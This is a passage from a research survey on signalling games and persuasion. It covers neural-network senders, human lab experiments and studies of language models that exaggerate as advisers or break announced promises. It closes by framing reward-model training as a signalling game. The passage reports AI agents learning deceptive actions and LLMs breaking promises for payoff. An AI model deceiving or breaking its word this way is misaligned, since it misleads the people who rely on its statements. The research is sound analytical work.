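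Distortion benefits this sender because its estimate for each rule includes the receiver's reaction to that rule. The sender in *The Algorithmic Advantage* can't learn this way because its receiver doesn't know when the sender is experimenting, and the sender's table has no entry for how a change in one state affects the rewards in others.

Sreenivas and Larson also derive how honest such a sender needs to be when the receiver has some information of its own. Suppose the sender recommends the receiver's best action with probability p and its own favourite action otherwise. A receiver that follows the advice earns pV + (1 − p)W, where V is its reward from its own best actions and W its reward from the sender's favourites. If it could earn U without advice, it will listen only if

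p ≥ (U − W)/(V − W).

The sender does best by choosing the lowest p that satisfies this condition. For example, if V is 10 and W is 2, a receiver that could earn 4 alone gets honest advice a quarter of the time, while one that could earn 8 alone gets it three-quarters of the time. The learned rule in their simulations also favoured the sender when the receiver's own observations were poor, and the receiver when they were good.

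## Do neural-network senders inform, manipulate or fall silent?

In experiments, neural-network senders have informed, manipulated and fallen silent, and small changes to the game often determine which they do. In an early experiment that resulted in silence, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (*Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, 2018) trained pairs of networks to divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries. Each network had its own hidden values for the items. The two took turns making proposals until one accepted the other's latest proposal, and if they ran out of turns, both got nothing.

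The agents could have up to two channels. One showed each agent the other's proposals, which were binding. Without it, an agent had to accept or refuse an offer it couldn't see. The other channel carried strings of arbitrary symbols that committed nobody to anything, so it was cheap talk.

Selfish agents, whose reward was their own share, jointly earned 77 per cent of the possible total with no channel, 75 per cent with the free channel alone and 87 per cent with both channels. Their free messages mostly repeated a single symbol. Agents whose reward was the sum of both shares earned 95 per cent with no channel and 99 per cent with the free channel. Cao and colleagues took the 99 per cent as evidence that language emerges only between cooperative agents, although the channel had added only four percentage points.

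In the standard case of Crawford and Sobel's model, some information survives until the sender's bias reaches 1/4. Cao and colleagues overstate this result when they cite it as showing that no communication is to be expected once interests diverge by a finite amount. Their agents' silence therefore needs another explanation, and they suggest that the agents had no later rounds in which to punish a misleading message.

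### An agent that gains from silence

Noukhovitch, LaCroix and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the game in *Emergent Communication under Competition* and found a different reason. When the agents couldn't see each other's proposals, the one that moved first took nearly everything, because the second learned to accept any offer. Adding the free channel changed almost nothing.

To test whether the agents had simply failed to invent a language, Noukhovitch and colleagues replaced the symbols with an easier choice of revealing or hiding each part of a proposal. The second agent revealed some of its proposals, but the first learned to hide everything. Hiding made sense for the first agent because its share fell when both sides could see the offers.

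They then changed how the game ended, so that an agent could accept a proposal only by repeating it. Both agents did badly without a channel, and the free channel improved both agents' rewards, though play remained somewhat chaotic and the total reward stayed low. In this version, at least, the payoffs had caused the silence. That explanation is less certain for the original experiment, because Noukhovitch and colleagues couldn't reproduce its free-channel results even with the original team's help.

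### A sender and receiver on a circle

Noukhovitch and colleagues designed a game on a circle that lets them vary the conflict smoothly. The sender sees its own target, a random angle, and sends one symbol. The receiver, whose target lies b degrees further round, then picks an angle. Each agent's loss is the angle between the receiver's choice and its own target. Both agents want the same choice when b = 0°, and whatever one gains the other loses when b = 180°.

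Suppose b is 60° and the sender's target is 100°, so the receiver's is 160°. If the receiver picks 160°, it loses nothing and the sender loses 60. If it picks 130°, each loses 30. When the messages carry no information, each loses 90 on average.

Both agents were small networks trained on about 480,000 games per run. At each of seven biases, Noukhovitch and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings and reported the one with the lowest total loss. That loss rose steadily with the bias. At low biases it was well below the 180 that the agents would lose without communication, but at a bias of 120° the messages conveyed almost nothing.

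They conclude that communication is proportional to cooperation. But part of this pattern is arithmetic, because the two losses add up to at least b whatever the action. The reported results are also the best of 100 combinations, so they may be better than what such networks usually achieve.

Crawford and Sobel's theory does not predict this result on a circle, although Noukhovitch and colleagues present the two as matching. In the standard model, each interval has to be 4b longer than the one before it, where b is the sender's bias. On a circle the last interval borders the first, so each interval would have to be longer than itself. If the receiver always responds to the same message in the same way, as theirs does, messages cannot affect the action in any equilibrium with positive bias.

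The information in these runs must therefore come from play outside equilibrium, as it did with the cycling sender in *The Algorithmic Advantage*. Noukhovitch and colleagues did not work out the equilibria of their game, but they report that their agents generally never settled on one policy. The circle probably helps. On a scale from 0 to 1, repeated exaggeration pushed more and more states into the same message at the top, whereas on a circle a sender can keep shifting its messages by b without reaching an end.

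### When informing the receiver hurts the sender

Noukhovitch and colleagues next let the sender transmit a number instead of a symbol. The number came from a normal distribution whose mean and spread the sender learned. Total losses were lower than with symbols, which would normally count as better communication. But at biases of 120° and 150°, the receiver nearly always found its own target, so the sender's loss was close to the bias, more than the 90 it would have lost if its messages had been meaningless.

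They call this *manipulation* by the receiver, following a usage in biology that covers exploitation by either the sender or the receiver. It isn't deception in Sobel's sense, because the receiver ends up with an accurate belief. They reserve *communication* for cases where both agents benefit.

The sender could have protected itself by sending the same number every time, but its training gave it little reason to start doing so. As long as the receiver responds to the number, the sender gains more by shifting it so that the receiver's action matches the sender's own target. The receiver then corrects for the shift, and the sender shifts again. The receiver may also have learned faster, because it could calculate how a change in its parameters would affect its loss, while the sender had to estimate the effect of its own changes from the messages it tried. This explanation is an inference from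 the design. Using numbers or symbols doesn't by itself determine the outcome, since another setup with numbers produced fair communication and some runs with symbols produced manipulation.

The sum of the two losses can't distinguish these outcomes, so Noukhovitch and colleagues propose using the sum of their squares. At a bias of 120°, the two measures compare as follows.

| Outcome | Receiver's loss | Sender's loss | Sum | Sum of squares |
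|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action halfway between the targets | 60 | 60 | 120 | 7,200 |
| Action on the receiver's target | 0 | 120 | 120 | 14,400 |
| No communication | 90 | 90 | 180 | 16,200 |

Squaring the losses favours the even split, but it still ranks exploiting the sender above silence, even though the sender would be better off silent. The ranking reverses only when the bias exceeds about 127°. Noukhovitch and colleagues offer the measure as a rough guide for choosing settings and recommend checking separately that both agents benefit. When the bias is small, both agents can pass that check even if the receiver gets everything it wants. At 60°, for example, a receiver that always hits its own target leaves the sender with a loss of 60, which is still better than silence for both.

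### Why influence is a poor measure of honesty

Researchers have also tried to measure communication by its effect on the receiver. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, distinguish *positive signalling*, where an agent's messages depend on what it observes or does, from *positive listening*, where messages change what another agent does. They trained networks to play simple two-player games and found messages that predicted the sender's next action but did not affect the other player.

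Researchers detect positive listening by changing the message while keeping the situation the same and recording how the other agent's action probabilities change. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) describes a related measure, how silencing one agent affects the others' behavior, which can serve as an extra reward for learning to communicate.

This works when agents share a goal, but it can reward the wrong sender when they don't. The client in the product example doesn't buy without advice. Silencing an honest adviser he trusts would change his decision on half the products, while silencing a trusted adviser who calls every product good would change it on all of them. The dishonest adviser has twice the influence, yet the client would lose half a point per product by trusting her and gain half a point by trusting the honest one.

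A receiver that learns should eventually ignore a dishonest adviser. In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) quote earlier researchers who rewarded agents for influencing others and found that listeners paid attention only when it benefited them. But a sender can have a large influence even when the receiver gains nothing. The professor's best rule for recommending students, for example, changes twice as many hiring decisions as honesty would, without benefiting the recruiter.

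### Deception through behaviour

Agents can mislead each other through their actions as well as their messages. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) cites a 2007 experiment by Floreano and colleagues in which teams of robots competed for food. The robots evolved deceptive signals that harmed their opponents, although nobody had designed them to deceive.

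The reinforcement learners that Aitchison and colleagues trained were slower to deceive. In their game, four blue players try to rescue a general, one red player tries to find and kill him, and a neutral green player harvests trees. Blue players can't see which team anyone else is on, so they must infer it from behaviour. In four of the eight training runs, the red player also earned a bonus for misleading actions. The bonus is −log ρ, where ρ is the factor by which Bayes' rule would multiply an observer's estimate of the probability that the player is red. It is positive when the action makes the player seem less likely to be red.

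The bonus raised red's average score from −8.71 to −7.21 on a scale from −10 to 10. Blue players assigned an average probability of 0.62 to others' true teams, compared with 0.71 without the bonus. A blue player who went only by the size of each team would have averaged 0.66. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that deception left blue worse informed than having no observations, but the margin of error on the 0.62 is 0.08, so this isn't clear.

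Without the bonus, red did not learn to hide its role, either because deception was of little use to it or because a useful way to deceive was hard to find. The neutral green player did become deceptive without a bonus. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that red had begun to imitate green, so green had to look like something else to avoid being shot by blue. An agent with no stake in the conflict may therefore learn to mislead others to protect itself.

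### What a sender gains by committing to a rule

None of these senders could commit in advance to a rule for choosing its signals. Economists call choosing such a rule *Bayesian persuasion*, and the standard example comes from a 2011 paper by Kamenica and Gentzkow. A defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, while the prosecutor earns 1 for any conviction. Without evidence, the judge acquits everyone. The prosecutor chooses a method of investigation, which the judge knows, and can't change the method after seeing the result.

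Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and a perfectly accurate investigation would lead the judge to convict only those 30. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates all 30 and also 30 of the 70 innocent defendants. An incriminated defendant is then as likely to be guilty as innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict, so he convicts 60. No investigation can produce more convictions, because at least half of those convicted must be guilty and only 30 defendants are. The judge is right about 70 defendants in 100, the same number as if he acquitted everyone.

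Without that commitment, the judge would ignore her as the client ignored the adviser on commission. Her rule persuades him because it satisfies an *obedience constraint*. Whenever the sender recommends an action, following the recommendation must be at least as good for the receiver, on average, as any other action. If the investigation incriminates a share x of innocent defendants, the constraint on convictions is

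0.3 − 0.7x ≥ 0,

so x can be at most 3/7.

### Penalising advice that the receiver would ignore

Two networks that learn together have trouble finding such a rule. The sender's early messages are nearly random, so the receiver learns to ignore them, and after that neither can restore communication alone. Lin and colleagues study this problem in *Markov signalling games*, which last many rounds. In each round, the sender sees the full state and sends a signal. The receiver, which sees only part of the state, then takes an action that determines both agents' rewards and influences the next state.

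They change the sender's training in two ways. An ordinary policy-gradient learner treats a message like any other action. Their *signalling gradient* also takes account of how a different message would change the receiver's choice. The sender adjusts its parameters in the direction

∇V ∝ E[W(s, a) · (∇ log φ(σ | s, o) + ∇ log π(a | o, σ))].

Here φ is the probability that the sender sends signal σ in state s when the receiver observes o, and π is the probability that the receiver then takes action a. W is the sender's expected total reward after that action, and ∇ is the rate of change with respect to the sender's parameters. The second term in the inner brackets is new.

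The other change is a penalty for violating the obedience constraints. Lin and colleagues extend these constraints to signals that describe the state instead of naming an action. The sender's rule violates them if, when the sender uses one signal, the receiver would earn more by responding as if it had heard another. They argue that naming actions leaves learners too little room for error, because the receiver can only obey or ignore a recommendation, and it will ignore recommendations after receiving bad ones.

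Lin and colleagues tested five methods on the game with the professor and the recruiter, using at least 15 random starts for each. With or without the signalling gradient, senders trained only on their own reward ended up sending useless messages, while those trained with the penalty learned the professor's best rule. DIAL, an older method that passes the receiver's learning signal back to the sender, led to honest recommendations. The signalling gradient did matter in a longer game on a small grid, where the sender wanted the receiver to reach a red apple but the receiver, which could see only its own position, was looking for a green one.

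Lin and colleagues argue that repeated interaction makes the commitment assumption unnecessary. Their results don't quite support this, because the senders that learned from repeated interaction alone fell silent. The designers supplied the commitment by penalising rules that a receiver wouldn't follow, and they gave the sender access to the receiver's policy during training. A sender whose parameters are fixed after training can't depart from its rule, but further training without the penalty might undo it.

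The same penalty can make a sender more honest than persuasion requires. Lin and colleagues measure honesty as the absolute difference between how often the professor sends a given signal for strong students and how often he sends it for weak ones. The difference is 0 for babbling, 0.5 for his best rule and 1 for full honesty. It rose when the researchers required the recruiter to gain by a larger margin or penalised violations more heavily. The margin also deals with a recruiter who looks ahead and might refuse to hire anyone until the professor becomes more honest.

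### Fixing the rule for an episode

In Sreenivas and Larson's second experiment, the receiver moves around a 10-by-10 grid collecting apples, which it values, and diamonds, which it doesn't. The sender sees the whole grid and can work out the best route for either party. At the start of each episode, the sender chooses p, the probability that it will recommend the receiver's best move instead of its own favourite, and the simulation enforces this commitment throughout the episode. Only the receiver uses a neural network, to decide whether to follow each recommendation.

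An angle describes the conflict between the sender and the receiver. At 0° the sender, like the receiver, values only apples. At 45° it values apples and diamonds equally, at 90° it values only diamonds, and at 180° it loses a point for each apple. The table gives the receiver's average reward per episode.

| Sender's interests | Receiver sees about 10% of the grid | Receiver sees about 50% |
|---|---|---|
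| No sender | −20.8 | 11.7 |
| 0° | 53.7 | 53.7 |
| 45° | 33.2 | 46.6 |
| 60° | 11.0 | 43.3 |
| 90° | −6.3 | 35.3 |
| 180° | −6.2 | 31.8 |

A sender facing a receiver with poor sight typically chose p = 0, yet the receiver still did better than it would have alone. With a better-sighted receiver, the sender chose higher values of p as long as the angle was below 90°.

At 180° the sender appears to have done worse than if it had stayed silent, like the exploited sender on the circle. The receiver's reward is always about 21 points below the number of apples it collects, which suggests a penalty for moving that applies to both agents. If so, a sender at 180° would have averaged about −21 with a poorly sighted receiver that got no advice, and about −54 with a better-sighted one. It actually averaged −35 and −75. The sender could not stay silent because the design forces it to recommend something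 at every step.

Sreenivas and Larson also let the sender charge a share of the receiver's reward. The sender then profits from apples too, so it has a reason to give better advice. At 45° and with poor sight, the payment made the advice more useful, and the receiver collected 59 apples per episode instead of 53. However, the receiver's reward fell from 33.2 to 5.5, while the sender's rose from 49.5 to 69.3. The simulation enforces this contract as well, although the receiver may reject it and play alone.

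### Writing the commitment into a prompt

*Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the signals with ordinary language. Two language models play the sender and receiver in text versions of the recommendation game, the courtroom and a game in which police announce which stretches of road they patrol. The models' parameters stay fixed. A search procedure proposes new prompts for each side, such as an instruction to write in a positive tone, and tests them against the other side's prompts. It adds the best to a pool and recalculates how often each side should use each prompt.

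Li and colleagues represent commitment by copying the parts of the sender's prompt that shape its messages into the receiver's prompt. The receiver can therefore see the sender's instructions, but nothing guarantees that the sender's model will follow them. Their courtroom game also removes the original reason for trusting the prosecutor, because she now selects from existing evidence instead of choosing an investigation before seeing its result.

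Li and colleagues compared the results with the calculated optimum and with the method of Lin and colleagues. In the first test, another language model scored how strongly each message supported the student or the prosecution, and the program rounded the score to yes or no. The senders largely reproduced the predicted mixture of honesty and lying. After ten rounds of search, the players could still gain about 0.1 by switching to their best replies, a noticeable amount in the recommendation and courtroom games, where nobody can earn more than 1. With free text, the results were slightly worse.

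Removing the commitment from the receiver's prompt hardly changed how often the sender lied, but removing the penalty for violating obedience constraints changed it substantially. Li and colleagues suggest that commitment may arise anyway from a sender's need for a good reputation. A simpler explanation is that the penalty made the commitment unnecessary, as it did for Lin and colleagues.

In a further version, the same receiver played five rounds and remembered the earlier ones. During the search, the sender's strategy moved from honesty towards lying, then back towards honesty as the receiver began to retaliate, and ended with a fairly low rate of lying. The receiver could also reject the sender's rule by ignoring its messages, which hurt both players. Li and colleagues therefore suspect that persuasion in repeated games is closer to bargaining, because a sender's commitment has little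 value unless the receiver accepts it.

The sender's honesty also depended on the language model's earlier training. With models that developers had trained to behave well, honesty rose, fell and rose again during the search, and ended at its maximum. With a version of Llama without this training, honesty was steady but didn't always reach the maximum. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that such training promotes honesty. But their measure counts only how often the sender describes a strong student as strong, a guilty defendant as guilty or a patrolled road as patrolled. The sender wants the receiver to believe all of these, so a lower score may reflect less skill at persuasion rather than more dishonesty.

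## How truthful are people and language models in the same games?

People who play the biased-sender game for money reveal more than the most informative equilibrium allows. Language models given only the rules do the same, but vary much less from one sender to the next.

### What people do

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) ran the game in a laboratory at UCLA, mostly with undergraduates. The sender saw a number s, equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and sent a message such as "The number I received is 5". The receiver then chose an action a from 1 to 9 and earned 110 − 10|s − a|^1.4 points. The sender's payoff had the same form, but her ideal action was s + d, where d is the bias. Players took new roles at random each round, never met the same partner twice and saw the full result before the next round. They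 exchanged their points for dollars at the end.

The numbers are 2 apart, so full revelation is an equilibrium as long as d is at most 1, half the gap. When d is above 2.5, babbling is the only equilibrium. The table compares the most informative equilibrium with what people did. Each cell gives the prediction and then the result. The middle columns show correlations, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

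| Bias d | Groups in equilibrium | State and message | Message and action | State and action | Sender's points | Receiver's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | all separate | 1.00 / 0.92 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.88 | 106.2 / 99.1 | 110.0 / 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 1, 3 / 5, 7, 9 | 0.75 / 0.90 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.83 | 89.5 / 88.8 | 95.4 / 93.5 |
| 2 | 1 / 3, 5, 7, 9 | 0.50 / 0.73 | 0.71 / 0.79 | 0.71 / 0.62 | 72.4 / 75.0 | 87.4 / 83.7 |
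| 4 | all together | 0 / 0.39 | 0 / 0.54 | 0 / 0.21 | 29.5 / 36.9 | 71.6 / 65.8 |

Less information got through as the bias rose, as Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. But whenever the theory predicts some vagueness, senders revealed more and receivers relied on the messages more than predicted. Cai and Wang call this *over-communication*. It was clearest at d = 4, where messages should have carried no information, and it did not appear to fade in a session of 31 rounds.

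The extra information didn't help the receivers much. At d = 4, the true number behind the message "5" was 1 in 44 per cent of cases and 5 in 29 per cent. Evidently, many senders had added the bias to the true number and many others had told the truth. By the payoff formula, a receiver who saw this message would have averaged 70 points by believing it and choosing 5, 69 by subtracting 4 and choosing 1, and 80 by choosing 3.

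Across all messages at this bias, receivers averaged 65.8 points, but they would have averaged 71.6 if they had ignored every message and always chosen 5. Senders earned 7 points more than in the babbling equilibrium because some receivers took their exaggerated messages literally.

Later experiments found the same habits. In *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, Minozzi and Woon (2025) let senders write freely because they suspected that people exaggerate only when they have to send numbers. Senders still exaggerated and over-communicated. People generally overstate the state, and their messages show little sign of the intervals that equilibrium theory predicts.

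The extra information can disappear with experience, at least when senders compete. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming*, Minozzi and Woon (2016) had two senders with privately known preferences advise one receiver. The senders exaggerated more over time and communication broke down, much as it did for the Q-learners that started from truthful play.

### Dislike of lying or limited reasoning?

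People may over-communicate because they dislike lying, or because they don't think far enough ahead about how the other side will respond. Cai and Wang mainly favor the second explanation. Their *level-k* approach sorts players by how many steps of reasoning they take. The simplest sender, the "truster", tells the truth, and the simplest receiver, the "believer", acts on it. The next sender, the "liar", expects a believer and so reports the state plus d. The next receiver, the "inverter", expects a liar and so subtracts d. Further steps follow the same pattern.

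About three-quarters of the players fitted one of these types. The mix of types, with some random error added, roughly reproduced the results, including average payoffs close to equilibrium. The gains and losses from mismatched pairs, such as a liar with a believer or a truster with an inverter, largely cancelled out in the averages.

This doesn't settle the matter, because a truster may be naive or may dislike lying, and her messages look the same either way. Cai and Wang also found that a second model, *quantal response equilibrium*, fitted well. In this model, players understand one another correctly and favour better options but don't always choose the best, much as under the softmax rule. So we can't tell from their data whether players hold mistaken beliefs or make noisy choices.

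A dislike of lying could explain why senders told the truth, but not why receivers did worse than they would have by ignoring the messages. When Cai and Wang gave some senders only a noisy signal of the number, the results hardly changed, which counts against the idea that receivers were merely deferring to an expert.

Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, made a more direct comparison by having the same Taiwanese subjects play both the five-number game, in a version that Wang, Spezio and Camerer designed in 2010, and a simpler one with three numbers. Subjects over-communicated again, but their play was closer to equilibrium in the simpler game. Having fewer numbers should make it easier to work out the other side's response, but there is no obvious reason it would make people dislike lying less. Limited reasoning therefore seems to be part of the explanation.

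People also dislike lying, but the quadratic game is poorly suited to detecting this. If the client believes whatever he hears, exaggerating by b raises the adviser's payoff by b² and lowers the client's payoff by b², so her gain and his loss can't vary separately. Gneezy's *Deception* uses a game in which the gain and the loss can vary separately. The sender knows what each option would pay both players and sends a message that may be true or false. The receiver then decides whether to follow it.

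Battigalli, Charness and Dufwenberg (2013), in a paper also called *Deception*, note that Gneezy's subjects lied mainly when they stood to gain a lot or when the lie cost the other player little. A fixed dislike of lying can't explain this pattern, because someone who would give up at most 2 dollars to avoid any lie should lie for 3 dollars whether the victim loses 1 dollar or 10. According to Battigalli and colleagues, caring about how the money is divided doesn't fit all of Gneezy's treatments either. They propose that people feel guilty about letting the other person down, which would also explain why people lie without discomfort in many other situations.

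The two explanations are compatible, and how much each contributes probably varies with the game. Gneezy's result suggests that conscience will restrain people only weakly when the victim's loss is small, as with a slight exaggeration in the quadratic game.

### Language models as advisers

Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender, in a study that made 39,569 model calls in total. In each prompt, they gave the model the true state to six decimal places, the bias, and either the sender's payoff formula or the action the sender wanted, and asked for one short message. They used 200 states at each of five biases. One version of the prompt was neutral, another told the model to maximise its payoff, and a third told it accurate and honest communication was important.

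They then sorted the states and the actions their decoder inferred from the messages into 20 equal bins and calculated the normalised mutual information between the two. The table gives the average across seven of the eight models. The researchers excluded the eighth, Llama-3.3-70B, under a rule they had set in advance, because 16 per cent of its messages broke the required format.

| Bias b | Intervals in the most informative equilibrium | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
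|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | full revelation | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed less as the bias rose, but at b = 0.12 they still conveyed 4.5 times as much information as the equilibrium allows. They mostly reported the state plus the bias. At b = 0.01, 99.5 per cent of reports were within 0.002 of that sum. Those reports cover all three prompts, so the models must have added the bias even when the prompt stressed honesty.

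Suppose a model with b = 0.12 sees a state of 0.50 and reports 0.62. A receiver who knows that the model adds 0.12 subtracts it and chooses 0.50, so the receiver loses nothing and the sender loses 0.0144. A receiver who takes the report literally chooses 0.62, so the receiver loses 0.0144 and the sender loses nothing. The next table averages these losses over all states, for a sender that always adds 0.12 and a receiver who can't choose an action above 1.

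| Receiver (b = 0.12) | Receiver's expected loss | Sender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 0.12 from every report | 0 | 0.0144 |
| Takes every report literally | 0.0132 | 0.0006 |
| Two-interval equilibrium | 0.0352 | 0.0496 |

Even the literal receiver does much better than the client in the two-interval equilibrium. The models add only the bias, which is the best amount to add if every receiver is literal. A sender who thought only half of the receivers were literal would have added twice as much. In Cai and Wang's terms, nearly all of the models are liars of the simplest kind, whereas people are a mixture of liars, trusters and others.

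"Liar" may be too strong, though, because most of the models' messages in these three versions were bare numbers. A message of "0.62" could mean "the state is 0.62", which is false, or "choose 0.62", which is a recommendation and can't be false in the same way. The prompts don't specify which meaning is intended, or that the receiver knows the bias, although Crawford and Sobel's theory depends on the receiver knowing it. A model that assumes the receiver doesn't know the bias and recommends its preferred action is responding sensibly to the prompt.

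The human and model results overlap at only one level of bias. If the five numbers in Cai and Wang's game stand for five equal parts of a scale from 0 to 10, their bias of 1.2 corresponds to b = 0.12. At that bias, people's messages had a correlation of 0.90 with the state, though a sender who always added the same amount to the state would have a correlation of 1. People's most striking behaviour came at the equivalent of b = 0.4, where only babbling is an equilibrium, but Hasani Balyani and colleagues didn't test models beyond b = 0.12. Their results therefore don't show whether models would still reveal the state when, in theory, receivers should ignore their messages.

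### Do the models know the equilibrium?

In another version of the prompt, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the models how many intervals the equilibrium divides the states into. The models still had to find the boundaries. The researchers looked for the interval stated in each message and compared it with the correct one.

All four reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, stated a correct interval at least some of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 84 to 99 per cent of its messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 per cent. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 ranged from 20 to 64 per cent. The other four models almost never did.

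A correct interval could come from calculation or from a remembered formula, so the researchers also gave the models a false hint that named two intervals too many. At b = 0.12, the prompt asked for four. The formula for interval lengths would then give the first interval a length of −0.47, so no such equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the false number and stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 per cent of its messages. No other model did so in more than 2 per cent. GPT-5.5 followed the prompt and sent labels such as "Interval 9". This is some evidence that Gemini checked the hint against the game. However, the formula is standard and has probably appeared in training data, so even Gemini may have recalled it instead of deriving it.

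The hint raised the sender's own loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias, as expected from the losses in the table above. The equilibrium is a best reply to a receiver who expects those intervals, but the decoder in this study adjusted to whatever messages the sender had sent, so vagueness could only make its guesses worse. Hasani Balyani and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models can play the equilibrium but don't tend to. They add that playing it would not have helped the sender here, so the result doesn't show what the models would do in a game where vagueness does help.

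Their analysis nearly missed the difference between the two groups of models because the software had two faults. The first was the decoder error described in the first section, which mixed interval numbers with interval endpoints. The second was in the step that counted intervals, which penalized each additional interval by 5.3 units when the total variation left to explain was only about 17. It could therefore never report more than two intervals, even for a perfect equilibrium sender. GPT-5.5 had stated the seven correct intervals for b = 0.01 to six decimal places, but the original software classified it as a sender with two. The researchers corrected both faults and now argue that studies of this kind need a measure taken directly from the messages.

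### Models that break announced promises

The same kind of model can look much less trustworthy when the message is about what it will do next. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six standard games with three to five players. Before choosing an action, each model saw its own public announcement and those of the other players in its prompt. The models broke their announcements in 56.6 per cent of cases.

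The researchers sorted these broken promises by who gained. In one game, a group suffers a large loss unless somebody volunteers, and each volunteer loses 1. If two players have said they will volunteer, one can withdraw and gain 1 without harming anybody, which Shi and colleagues call win-win. In another game, five players each have 5 tokens, and the tokens they contribute to a common pool grow by half before everyone shares them equally. If all five contribute everything, each ends up with 7.5. A player who promises 5 tokens but gives none makes a selfish deviation, ending up with 11 while the others get 6.

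Models took a win-win deviation in 73 per cent of the cases where one was available, and a selfish deviation in 38 per cent of the cases where one was available. This resembles Gneezy's finding that people care about the victim's loss. But the two kinds of opportunity mostly arise in different games, so the difference may come from the games.

Overall, the nine models broke their announcements 56.6 per cent of the time. Three of the games offer two actions and three offer six. Shi and colleagues covered every combination of announcements, so a player whose actions didn't depend on its own announcement would break it half the time in the two-action games and five-sixths of the time in the six-action games, which averages 66.7 per cent if each game counts equally. GPT-5-mini broke its announcements at exactly this rate in groups of every size. The nine-model average is lower, so the models'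 announcements had some influence on their actions as a group, though not much. The influence was strongest for Qwen3-30B, which broke its announcements 29.4 per cent of the time.

They had little reason to give any, because the prompt told each model to maximise its final payout, and its own past announcement had no effect on that payout. The researchers also assigned the announcement instead of letting the model make it. They argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably break its own too. This is plausible, but people often feel more bound by a promise they chose to make, and the experiment doesn't test whether models are also more likely to keep a promise they chose.

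Shi and colleagues also had GPT-5.1 read the explanations that models gave for 20,428 broken promises. Most explanations showed little or no awareness that a promise was being broken, and the researchers infer that models usually pursue the payoff without reflecting on the promise. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so the explanations may leave out things the model took into account.

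### Messages that steady behaviour

Messages can affect how models play even when promises aren't binding. In *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, Lorè and Heydari (2026) had pairs of small models play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. When the models could exchange a sentence before each round, the average cooperation rate usually changed more smoothly. Lorè and Heydari contrast this with human over-communication, but smoothness doesn't measure how much the messages revealed, so it can't support that comparison.

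An average can also hide what individual players do. If all of them alternate between two actions, but half start with one and half with the other, the average stays flat. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) therefore counted how often each agent changed its action from one round to the next. They used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, four games and six ways of describing the situation, with 100 pairs for each combination.

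Agents changed their action 63.8 per cent of the time without messages and 18.9 per cent with them. Messages made play significantly steadier in 71 of the 96 comparisons and less steady in five. Qwen and Granite account for most of the average effect. Without messages, they switched more than 90 per cent of the time, often alternating with their partners between joint cooperation and joint defection. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this pattern earns each player 3 and then 1, an average of 2, while steady cooperation would earn 3. Messages reduced switching by only 14.5 percentage points for Gemma and 8.3 for Falcon, the other two models.

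With messages, the agents also cooperated more and earned more. Cheap talk therefore changed their behaviour, but these results don't measure honesty. An agent that promised to cooperate in every round and always defected would count as perfectly steady.

### Why a model reveals too much in one game and breaks its word in another

Claude Sonnet 4.5 took part in both the adviser study and the promise study. As an adviser, it was in the group that revealed far more than the equilibrium allows. In the promise study, it broke 56.6 per cent of its announcements, the same as the average. Both results could come from one simple rule, which is to choose whatever earns the most if everyone else takes words at face value.

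For an adviser with b = 0.12 and a state of 0.50, that rule leads to the message "0.62". The message is meant to move the receiver to 0.62, but anyone who knows the bias can work out the state from it. To hide the state, the model would have to anticipate a suspicious receiver and make its claims vague enough for him to believe. In the game with tokens, the model takes the others' announced contributions as given and finds, in a single step of reasoning, that keeping its own tokens earns 11 instead of 7.5.

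The rule is inferred from two studies with different designs, and it can't be complete, because most models kept their promises more often than it implies. Researchers could test it by stating in the prompt that the receiver knows the bias and will correct for it. A model that follows the rule mechanically would still add 0.12, while one that reasons about the receiver would change its message.

In all of these studies of language models, the incentives were part of the prompt. Cai and Wang's human players, by contrast, earned money for their choices and saw the payoff from each message. The advisers in the study by Hasani Balyani and colleagues sent one message about each state and never learned what the receiver did, and no reward changed their parameters. They tend to add exactly the bias because of their earlier training and how they read the instructions. A sender that learned from the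 game's rewards would learn to add more than the bias if doing so moved the receiver closer to the action the sender wanted.

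## What happens when a language model is trained to be believed?

Developers often finish training a language model by rewarding answers that a judge approves. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the language model learns to write answers that score highly. Some developers use another language model as the judge.

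The training is a signalling game. The model is the sender, the judge is the receiver, and the state is the correct answer, which the judge can't fully check. The judge approves or rejects each answer, and the model is rewarded for approval whatever the truth is, like an adviser who earns a commission on every sale. If the judge couldn't check anything, the answers would be pure cheap talk, and a sophisticated judge would ignore them. Approval can reward accuracy only because the judge can check some of the answers, or parts of them.

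### When a wrong answer outscores "I don't know"

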